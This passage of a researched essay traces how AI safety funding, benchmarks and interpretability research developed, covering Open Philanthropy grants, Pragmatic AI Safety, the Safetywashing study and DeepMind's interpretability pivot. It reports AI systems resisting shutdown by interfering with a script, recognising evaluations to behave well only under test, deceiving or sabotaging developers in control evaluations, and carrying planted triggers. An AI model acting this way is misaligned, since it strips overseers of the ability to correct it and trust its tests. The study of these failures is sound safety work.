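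Most of the 2021 grants ran for three years, so together they came to about $1.8 million a year. GARD probably spent several times as much. Open Philanthropy mostly supported people who were already well known in the field. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, who received nearly half the money, had written the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others. Hein had helped build RobustBench, and Wagner had co-written the 2018 study that broke seven published defences.

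These grants therefore did little to bring their direct recipients into robustness. They may have brought in students. Xie's second grant, for instance, covered salaries and other costs for two graduate students, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.)

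Catherine Olsson, who had co-organised the bird-or-bicycle contest, investigated at least eight of the twelve grants for Open Philanthropy. She had argued in 2019 that adversarial examples could be worth researching even where no real attacker would use them. That would be a good reason to pay for basic robustness research, but Open Philanthropy did not publish her reasons for these grants, and most of the public descriptions are only two or three sentences long.

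Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions leave out almost everything that would show how the grants affected their recipients. Mądry and the others may have written detailed proposals about advanced AI, or they may have received the money simply to continue their work. Open Philanthropy did not disclose whether they had to report on their progress, or whether they could spend the money on further research into 8/255 perturbations. It gave a fuller rationale only for a much smaller payment of $2,351, which reimbursed Steinhardt and three others for technology costs. It expected this payment to speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness", a goal within the field, but did not explain how such progress would prevent a catastrophe.

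In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave the Stanford professor Percy Liang $1.5 million for AI safety and alignment research. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, it hoped the grant would help build a pipeline of younger alignment researchers. None of the descriptions of the robustness grants mentions this hope. Perhaps the staff also hoped for this from those grants, but they evidently could say so when it was a main purpose.

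### A call with a stated problem

Two Open Philanthropy employees, Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, ran the October call. Beckstead had also investigated the robustness grants to Brendel and Xie, so the same staff were partly responsible for both. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, they offered up to $1 million over two years for projects in four directions:

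- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.
- Improving human feedback, so that people can train systems on tasks that are too complex or slow for them to judge unaided.
- Interpretability, and in particular the mechanistic understanding of large networks.
- Truthful and honest AI, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

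Adversarial robustness was not on the list.

Bergal and Beckstead began with their fear that AI systems more capable than people might acquire goals nobody wanted, seek power to achieve them, and leave humanity with little or no influence over the future. They described several ways training on human feedback could produce such a system. People might be unable to judge its work, or it might learn to deceive them. It might also behave well throughout training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. In the worst case, it would behave well during training in order to get its developers to release it.

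Interpretability was supposed to help with the failures that appear only after training. Olah (2021) wrote the detailed case for it.

### Why Olah thought testing was not enough

Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that developers can anticipate or easily see in a model's behaviour, and he thought it reasonable to hope that developers would fix them with human feedback. Nobody had an equally clear plan for unknown problems, which developers don't think to test for.

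Developers' tests can miss even a problem they anticipate. A model might behave well on inputs that resemble its training data and fail on others. In the extreme case, called a *treacherous turn*, the model understands how its developers are training it, behaves well only until training ends, and then pursues different goals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* considers a plan to keep an AI in a closed environment and release it once it has proved friendly. Bostrom objects that a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both have a reason to behave well inside, since both want to get out. The unfriendly one would reveal itself only when people could no longer stop it.

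An example shows why this is worse than an ordinary fault. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and dangerous ones fail it nine times in ten. A model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 10%, and more tests of the same kind won't lower it.

Software engineers face a milder version of this problem, and they read the code as well as testing it. Olah compared a network's weights to a program in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out. If researchers could translate the weights into algorithms that people understand, auditors could look for dangerous behaviour without triggering it first.

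His evidence that this might work came from the Circuits articles and from a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Because work on bias usually focuses on a few categories such as race and gender, Olah called these findings a proof of concept that interpretability can reveal unexpected concerns. They do show that, but CLIP was not a deceptive model, and finding one worrying neuron is much easier than showing that a network contains no dangerous plan.

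Olah acknowledged that the field was far from such an assurance. He estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, more than for any other model. The largest circuit they had worked out, the curve circuit, was many orders of magnitude smaller than a language model. He hoped to find structure that would reduce the work. Recognising families of rotated or resized units, like the curve detectors, can make circuits in the early layers of vision networks up to 50 times simpler. He also imagined finding that 0.1% of a language model handled all its social reasoning, so that auditors looking for deception could start there.

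Neurons with several unrelated meanings were another obstacle. An auditor would suspect bias if a "female" neuron excited a "nurse" neuron, but could conclude little if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excited a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. One theory was that these neurons arise because models need to represent more features than they have neurons. A high-dimensional space contains many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a model can give each feature its own direction, spread over several neurons, with little interference.

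Olah's case that developers need something besides testing is stronger than his case that circuits will provide it. When 70% of a network is unexplained, the dangerous part could be in that 70%. The treacherous turn could also have been an argument for robustness research, because an attacker searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour might find the one that triggers the turn. Nobody at Open Philanthropy publicly made that argument for the 2021 robustness grants.

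### What applicants had to explain

Anyone could apply by submitting a project description of two to five pages. The description had to set out the planned steps and the hoped-for result, and explain how that result would help prevent the failures Bergal and Beckstead had described or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI would take control from people. Applicants were to devote most of it to the steps and the result, but the staff said they would examine the explanation of impact critically.

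| | Robustness grants | October 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three years | Up to two years |
| Published purpose | To improve AI safety | To make progress on alignment |
| Explanation of how the work reduces risk | Not public | Required |
| Progress reports | Not public | Every six months, plus a final report |

As far as the public record shows, the robustness grants supported research programmes as they stood, whereas the call required researchers to connect a project to a particular alignment problem. The call therefore does better on the attention test. A professor who writes a page about power-seeking AI to win a grant has to learn what the problem is, even if they then forget about it. Bergal and Beckstead wrote that researchers who understood their views would probably do better work.

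The open application also makes it harder to tell what the call achieved. Researchers who found the problem far-fetched did not have to apply, so the applicants were probably more sympathetic to it from the start.

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. In an early list, it named six interpretability recipients: David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The total for all directions was then $14,459,002. By March 2024 it had raised the total to $15,700,072, added Surya Ganguli of Stanford and dropped MacDiarmid and Wang. The total has since risen to $16,604,737, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion.

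Open Philanthropy did not publish a separate total for interpretability. Its successive lists name 28 recipients, and the latest total averages about $590,000 per recipient. At that rate, the eight interpretability researchers would have received about $4.7 million, less than the robustness researchers received in 2021. If the real figure is near this, the amount of safety money can't explain why interpretability became more closely tied to alignment.

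### Little evidence of an effect

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation of either set of grants, although the recruitment post *New roles on my team* gives building "thriving fields" as an aim of its technical safety team. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) comes closest. It says that many researchers have switched into safety research in recent years and produced impactful work, but gives no names or numbers.

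Some robustness grantees moved closer to catastrophic risk. In June 2025 Dawn Song received $3.39 million to build a benchmark for how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. The grant was ten times the size of her 2021 grant from the same funder, and she won it through a call for work on measuring dangerous capabilities. That call explains her choice of project more directly than the 2021 grant does. Kolter joined an AI safety programme in 2025 to study why attacks designed for one model also work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. That topic is closer to his earlier subject. Hein's university profile lists robust, safe and explainable machine learning among his interests and does not mention catastrophe.

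The evidence for interpretability is no stronger. Bau received a further $562,128 over two years to study large language models, which suggests that Open Philanthropy liked his work, but Raghunathan and Xie also received second grants for robustness. One reader commented under Olah's text on the Alignment Forum that they had begun to reproduce results from the Circuits articles, and linked to the code. This is weak evidence of recruitment, because the forum's readers were probably already interested in AI safety.

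A later interpretability grant was more openly meant to bring people in. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* provided $737,000 over two years for research, free course materials and a mentorship programme. None of the 2021 descriptions of robustness grants mentions anything similar.

### How the 2025 call ranked the two fields

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had listed adversarial machine learning as the first topic in its call for safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. It starred its favourite areas and warned that it would set a high bar for a few others.

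| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half of the starred areas were in adversarial machine learning, but few of RobustBench's entries would have qualified. In the starred area on harmful inputs, *TAIS RFP* (2025) asked for inputs that make a model competently pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid. Open Philanthropy excluded plain mistakes, such as classifying a cat as guacamole, and expected them to disappear as models improved. It also cared more about inputs that cause harm by accident than about deliberate attacks, whereas GARD had been set up to defend against human attackers.

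Other starred areas studied practical versions of Olah's worry. In one, researchers in effect create a treacherous turn in the laboratory by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, then test whether standard safety methods can detect or remove the behaviour. In another, called *control evaluations*, one team plays AI systems trying to sabotage their developers, and a second team tries to get useful work from the systems anyway, or at least catch the sabotage.

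Adversarial training had worked poorly on language models, so some researchers had begun to search for harmful patterns in a model's activations instead of its inputs. They usually kept the old perturbation limit, searching only a small ball around activations they had already seen. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the inputs causing rare, serious failures might produce activations far outside that ball. It suggested replacing the ball with an ellipsoid, to search further in the directions where activations normally vary most. It also suggested, as an alternative, measuring distance with a sparse autoencoder, the interpretability tool used to find the missing curve detectors, so a student on that project would need to know both fields.

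A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a forum version of the guide, regretted how little of the programme was about making systems do what their developers intend. The commenter saw the search for alternatives to adversarial training as the main exception.

Open Philanthropy was more critical of interpretability, observing that its real-world uses had so far been limited and that it had rarely beaten methods that don't look inside the model. The one starred area under model transparency was for applying interpretability techniques to useful, realistic tasks, including finding adversarial inputs. Four years earlier, Open Philanthropy had funded interpretability on the strength of an argument, but now it also wanted benchmarks to compare methods, with standard problems that a good method should be able to solve.

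## Pragmatic AI Safety and the case for recruiting through benchmarks

Three years before Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in a series of forum posts called Pragmatic AI Safety that much of AI safety could work through standard problems and scores. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley and went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Olah blamed the chase for benchmark scores for much of what was wrong with machine learning, but Hendrycks and Woodside thought it was a large part of why machine learning worked.

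### Borrowing the habits of machine learning

Older safety research was mostly theoretical, and its researchers did not agree on which problems to study or how to recognise a solution. A few people can work like that, but Hendrycks and Woodside thought such research could not absorb many more. One reason may be that newcomers need an experienced person to judge their evidence, as they did in the Circuits project. Safety teams at AI companies got faster feedback from experiments, but their work often made models more capable too, so thousands of people joining them could make the danger arrive sooner.

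Machine learning had already absorbed thousands of people and solved problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins and playing poker better than humans. Hendrycks and Woodside credited researchers' habits of breaking a distant goal into small, simplified problems, much as a bicycle designer might use a wind tunnel before a race, and of attaching a score to each problem. With scores, researchers can detect small improvements, which can add up over many papers, and compare methods that have nothing else in common. Ideally a computer produces the score, because human judges, which the bird-or-bicycle contest had depended on, are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

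Researchers then compete, and anonymous reviewers decide which papers get into the big conferences. Hendrycks and Woodside knew that this process is unreliable. In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77.5% if they had chosen at random. Hendrycks and Woodside still defended anonymous review, because young researchers rarely hear blunt criticism any other way and because authors take more care when they expect it. They said it also guards against insularity, and warned that effective altruists, who were prominent in AI safety, had an incentive to believe that the most important research came from their own circle.

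Influence in machine learning is very uneven. Among researchers who led at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to such papers. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that safety needed some of these highly cited researchers. Most were unsympathetic, and money was unlikely to win them over, since many had chosen academia over better-paid jobs, but an interesting, well-defined problem might attract them.

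Pragmatic AI Safety's best argument for recruiting is that datasets and people outlast methods. New methods regularly make old ones obsolete, and very little computer vision research from before 2012 still matters. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, their algorithms would have been useless by 2022, but some of them would have become professors with students of their own. On this view, a benchmark can be worth having even if every method at the top of it turns out to be a dead end. This is probably the best defence of RobustBench, but it only works if the people who came for the benchmark stay interested in safety.

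Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and classed about 2% as related to safety. He and Woodside wanted more than 30% of machine learning research to be related to safety.

### One list of problems, two sets of reasons

Pragmatic AI Safety reports that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of alignment and dismissed discussions of superintelligence as science fiction. A recruiter therefore had to present the safety problems without mentioning superintelligence.

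In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already written a version for that audience. They sorted the work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend computer networks. Their reasons came largely from the history of engineering. To argue against waiting, they cited an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also described how Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and how two crashes then killed 346 people.

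A year later, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that the paper had left out a full discussion of *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. Their fifth post revisited many of the same problems and gave existential risk as the motive for working on each.

The 2021 paper introduces adversarial robustness with software that detects intruders and malware. In the 2022 version, one AI system scores how good an outcome would be for people, and a second system looks for the actions with the highest scores. If the scoring system makes mistakes, the second system will find and exploit them, just as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong.

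The omission was only partial. Under the heading of alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues made the same point about learned reward functions. They also discussed models that might deceive people to win approval, as well as simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when a monitor was watching. In an appendix, they rated each problem's importance by how directly progress on it would reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes".

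A student who read the whole paper would therefore meet most of the mechanisms that worry alignment researchers, far more than a RobustBench entrant had to learn, but would not learn that Hendrycks went into AI because of existential risk. This matters when the student has to choose between two versions of a problem. Someone who wants safer cars has good reason to study stickers on road signs, while existential risk is a better reason to study how a learned scoring system holds up against a strong optimiser. Work on either problem could be published as adversarial robustness at the same conference.

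Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with a less direct link to existential risk could drift off course, especially if the people doing it did not share the original motive. They said researchers and funders who did share it should maintain the field and keep it relevant. The history of the perturbation limit suggests that this is hard, since most researchers kept to the limit even after Goodfellow and others urged them to move on. Hendrycks and colleagues also advised against focusing too heavily on any one simplification, and gave the perturbation limit as their example.

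Some academics who joined because of the Boeing story might feel manipulated when they learn the rest. But Hendrycks and Woodside published their explanation, and the argument from past accidents is good even for readers who think existential risk is nonsense.

### How they rated robustness and transparency

The fifth post gives each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. More dots mean a stronger case for working on it. These are some of its twelve areas:

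| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (which includes interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden "Trojan" behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Making models averse to power | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Robustness, which the 2021 appendix had given only two dots, scored well on importance because Hendrycks and Woodside considered high reliability necessary for safe superintelligence. They also thought work on images was more useful than it looked. Attackers can follow gradients through an image model, which makes them much stronger than attackers of text models, so work on images is practice for defending against powerful future optimisers. They also listed helping to build the safety community as a benefit of robustness.

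They set out objections to every area without endorsing all of them. For robustness, the objections were that:

- most researchers study particular small perturbations and neglect unforeseen attacks and large distortions;
- little knowledge seems to carry over from images to text;
- current defences make models much less accurate;
- two sufficiently intelligent systems might collude, so that a robust scoring system would offer no protection.

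Transparency was the only area with the lowest mark for both neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that it had always struggled to find a solid approach. Their objections included that DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without solid results, and that the field had no metrics, although metrics drive progress in machine learning. They also objected that researchers treated transparency as a "god of the gaps", expecting it to solve whatever they did not know how to solve, when someone worried about deceptive models, for example, could work on detecting deception directly.

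Another objection, to the Circuits approach in particular, is that a person might not understand a network even with a label on each of its millions of neurons, because the parts of a complex system behave differently together than they do alone. Hendrycks and Woodside compared this to biology, where knowing the mechanisms of anatomy is of limited help in predicting whether a new drug will work.

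The neglectedness rating is less convincing for mechanistic interpretability than for transparency as a whole. Explanation methods had many researchers and rich funders in 2022, but few of those researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability. The complaint that the field lacks metrics is also partly circular, because anyone who thinks progress comes from metrics will always find a field without them unpromising.

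The post does cite a concrete failure of transparency tools, which had not found special behaviour that another person had planted in a model. Olah's auditing game was meant to test whether they could, and Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a very similar test in 2021. This kind of test had support from people who otherwise disagreed about benchmarks.

### Teaching the approach

Hendrycks and Woodside called for workshops, prizes and more funding to bring researchers into AI safety. Hendrycks also created the ML Safety Course, with recorded lectures and review questions, and the Center for AI Safety runs a second course called AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. Hendrycks offered a place to work with him through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment mentors. According to one applicant's notes, Kay's *SERI MATS*, applicants had to summarise two of the Pragmatic AI Safety posts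 and could earn bonus points for substantive disagreement.

This is weak evidence on the recruitment test. An engineer from the oil and gas industry with no work experience in machine learning completed the ML Safety Course, but did so while on Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers. Anyone who applied to SERI MATS had presumably heard of alignment too. High enrolment would not settle the question either, unless someone asked the students beforehand what worried them and looked at their work some years later. Hendrycks's own career doesn't help answer it, because he was already worried when he started.

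### What the safety scores measured

The approach works only if benchmark scores measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for a wide range of benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Hendrycks had the idea for the study, and several of the researchers worked at his centre, so the test came from within the group that favoured the approach.

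They first collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering things like mathematics, medicine and common sense. These results form a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and the researchers rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is:

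$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to tell apart from another ability test. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low.

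| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to naturally confusing photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to older trick questions in text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Helpfulness in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resistance to automatically generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
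| Resistance to small image perturbations | PGD on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

(Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. For the two image benchmarks, capability means ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.)

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise these scores by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. Someone who joined the field to improve TruthfulQA scores might have spent years on ordinary capability research without realizing it.

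The result for small perturbations is a problem for using the correlation to choose research topics. That benchmark uses the 8/255 limit familiar from RobustBench, and its correlation with capability is easily low enough to pass. Ren and colleagues cautioned that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, and the field spent a decade on this measure even though it had little to do with catastrophe. A strongly negative correlation also needs care, because a model can do well on WMDP simply by being ignorant, so the score largely measures capability in reverse.

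A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because researchers can hold the model fixed and compare two safety methods on it. Ren and colleagues replied that norms for using benchmarks this way don't last. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes a set of unambiguous questions meant only for comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on that set as a safety measure, even though its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

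Their broadest conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, goes further than the evidence. Part of their case is that scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, have a 77.7% correlation with general capabilities. Researchers use GPQA to study *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. These experiments test whether a supervisor can get the right answer out of a more knowledgeable system, so the questions have to be hard. The correlation shows that GPQA scores are a poor measure of safety, but it is weak evidence about the oversight methods.

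Others in the safety community objected to the underlying rule that safety research should avoid improving capabilities. One critic argued that following it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. The critic also argued that smarter systems are less likely to cause some accidents, such as starting a war by misreading the situation. Ren and colleagues accepted that capability can reduce accidents, but pointed out that it also makes misuse more dangerous.

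The models in the study are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures have probably changed. Ren and colleagues expected such changes and recommended checking benchmarks regularly. They thought ANLI and ImageNet-A might have measured something distinct in earlier models but stopped doing so as models improved.

### Better metrics

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from safety engineering and found different faults. Of these benchmarks, 170 (81%) tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. These figures support Olah's worry about problems that nobody thinks to test for. Those two did find some unforeseen behaviour, including herding among groups of models, so benchmarks can sometimes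 reveal what nobody predicted.

The scores were also crude. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate or equivalent, which counts a rude remark and a recipe for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A pass rate also doesn't measure how often dangerous situations arise. Suppose two chatbots each receive a million requests a day and comply with 2% of the dangerous ones. If one in a thousand requests to the first chatbot is dangerous, compared with one in ten thousand to the second, the first fails 20 times a day and the second fails twice.

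Both groups wanted to keep using benchmarks. Yu and colleagues made ten recommendations and wrote a checklist for designers. For example, they wanted designers to state which risks a benchmark leaves out; only 34% did so. Ren and colleagues asked designers to report how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with capability and to look for safety properties that don't follow from capability.

Their study includes a case where a better metric clearly helps. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. If p(c) is the share of answers that are right when the model's confidence is c, the score splits into two parts:

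$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big]$$

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, regardless of its calibration. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always gives 85% confidence but is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, yet it gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the first part, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

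Calibration has an exact definition, so they could see which part of the score didn't belong and repair this metric. Deception and power-seeking are not defined as precisely, and a researcher can't tell from a score alone when it has stopped measuring them. Transparency was even further behind, with no well-established benchmarks to test, so Ren and colleagues left it out of their study.

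## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and its turn to measured tasks

The interpretability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found missing began to appear in 2025. That December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its work by measurable tasks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had trained many of the field's newcomers, so his reasons for the change were likely to influence people well beyond the team.

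### From a handful of people to hundreds

Nanda entered the field in 2020 or 2021, drawn by Olah's work on image models, and later worked for Olah at Anthropic. In July 2025 he gave an interview to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The host, Rob Wiblin, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda spoke of "a couple of hundred people". Neither explained how he had counted, but the 100 conference papers of 2025 are consistent with a field of about that size.

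Nanda had supervised about 50 people, largely through MATS, a mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS. Participants work full time for a few months and meet their mentor once a week. He found this was often enough for a newcomer to the field to produce a paper for a top conference within three or four months. The people he had met through the programme included undergraduates, professors, software engineers and researchers from quantitative finance.

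Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to spread people sensibly across AI safety should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". Wiblin's summary of the episode has a blunter heading, "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda still wanted more talented people in every area of safety, including his own, but he worried that few people seemed excited about making AI safe. He named adversarial robustness, which had been the crowded field a decade earlier, as one of the neglected subjects.

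Nanda called interpretability a "nerd snipe", a problem so absorbing that technical people can't leave it alone. He compared networks to alien brains that are changing the world, and the field promises to explain them. It produces striking results, and he thought its researchers were better at publicising their work than most people in safety. A beginner can start with a free online notebook and good tutorials, without much computing power. Nanda also finds the short feedback loops very motivating. Other alignment researchers add that interpretability projects have a clear scope, show visible progress, and seem less strange than most alternatives to academics who have never thought about alignment.

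RobustBench had some of the same attractions. Studying the curve detectors took months, but an experiment on a small language model can give a result the same afternoon, though judging what the result means still takes experience.

Nanda also said that many people now in interpretability would not otherwise be doing safety work, and that he might be one of them. This is a mentor's impression rather than a survey, but it is some of the most direct evidence that the field brings new people into safety work.

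### Drawn to the puzzle

The same appeal worried critics. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who trains newcomers to AI safety in France, examined the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce risk and found nearly all of them weak. He thought detecting deception by inspecting a network was out of reach, and preventing it was more workable. He also argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical safety work. One of the better arguments he found for the field was its value for outreach, since it makes an engaging introduction to AI research.

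One reply was that researchers are not interchangeable. Someone with a machine learning background may do good interpretability work but poor conceptual work, so moving that person could leave safety research worse off. Another was that tractable projects train people who can later move to other subfields. Nanda, who made both points, thought he would be much less effective in another subfield, but also that someone struggling to get into any part of safety could learn useful technical skills from interpretability. Cody Rushing, whom he mentored, went on to work full time at Redwood Research on AI control, the effort to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile.

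These replies are in tension, because the harder it is for researchers to switch fields, the weaker the training argument becomes. Nanda's advice to newcomers partly resolves this. He thinks the strongest entrants often have talents that suit one field, while people who are indifferent between fields should probably choose a less crowded one. Those who are indifferent could move after a year or two, but Rushing is only one example of such a move, and nobody seems to have counted how many people make it.

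People can also leave for jobs that have nothing to do with safety. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post, compares interpretability researchers to the scientists of the space race, whose rockets shared much of their technology with nuclear missiles. The post argues that AI companies favour interpretability because a developer who can see inside a model can also find ways to make it more capable, and that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs. Its main example is Hyena, whose designers used interpretability benchmarks in developing an efficient alternative to a standard component of language models. Sceptics answered that interpretability had not yet made any major contribution to capabilities. The point about careers is harder to dismiss, since the skills that let someone move into AI control are also the ones a product team would hire for.

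### Two communities

Many interpretability researchers came from somewhere else entirely. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe traced the history in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, had studied the insides of language models for years before a separate community grew up around the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word:

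| | Narrow use | Broad use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Work that makes causal claims about a model | Any study of a model's internals |
| Cultural | Work by the newer community, with its ties to AI safety | All interpretability research |

Two researchers from different communities could therefore run the same experiment, and only one would call it mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed the confusion to the divide between the communities and noted that the older one had also begun to adopt the label.

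The divide matters for the attention test because both communities run these experiments. If the newer community thinks more about catastrophic risk, the experiments can't be the cause. The more likely causes are its forums, mentors and programmes such as MATS.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that academics and safety researchers still talked less than he would like. But they do collaborate, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from safety organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. Nanda recommends the paper to beginners, so many of them now read work by both groups in one place.

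### The pivot

Nanda had hoped that researchers might understand everything important inside a model. By 2025 he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous success to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". Models had turned out to be messy, and he no longer expected anyone to understand one well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceptive. He didn't expect any other method to guarantee this either.

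*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes what the team would do instead. A researcher chooses a goal that would help AGI go well, called a North Star, and then finds a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researcher more confident of progress toward the goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and uses complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda and colleagues called on others who shared their goals, in universities as well as companies, to work the same way.

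One participant had given similar advice in an earlier forum debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, arguing that immediately useful projects would keep the field healthy because other people can judge them in simple ways.

The team had already ended one project early by following its own rule, without needing to look inside a network. In a published demonstration, a language model given some easy maths problems had interfered with a script that was about to shut it down, as if to preserve itself. The team first read the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, which was that it had been told to finish the problems and couldn't do so if it was switched off. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, and the resistance fell to zero.

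### A test that the model recognised

The team's main example came from another company, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran their existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and when it noticed, it chose the most ethical action. Olah had warned of this kind of problem four years earlier.

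A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Let *h* be the list of activations at some point in the network and *v* a direction that represents the thought "this is a test". Researchers can often find such a direction by averaging the activations on inputs that have some property, averaging them on inputs that lack it, and taking the difference. They then subtract some amount α of it:

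$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time when the thought was suppressed, though not completely removed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

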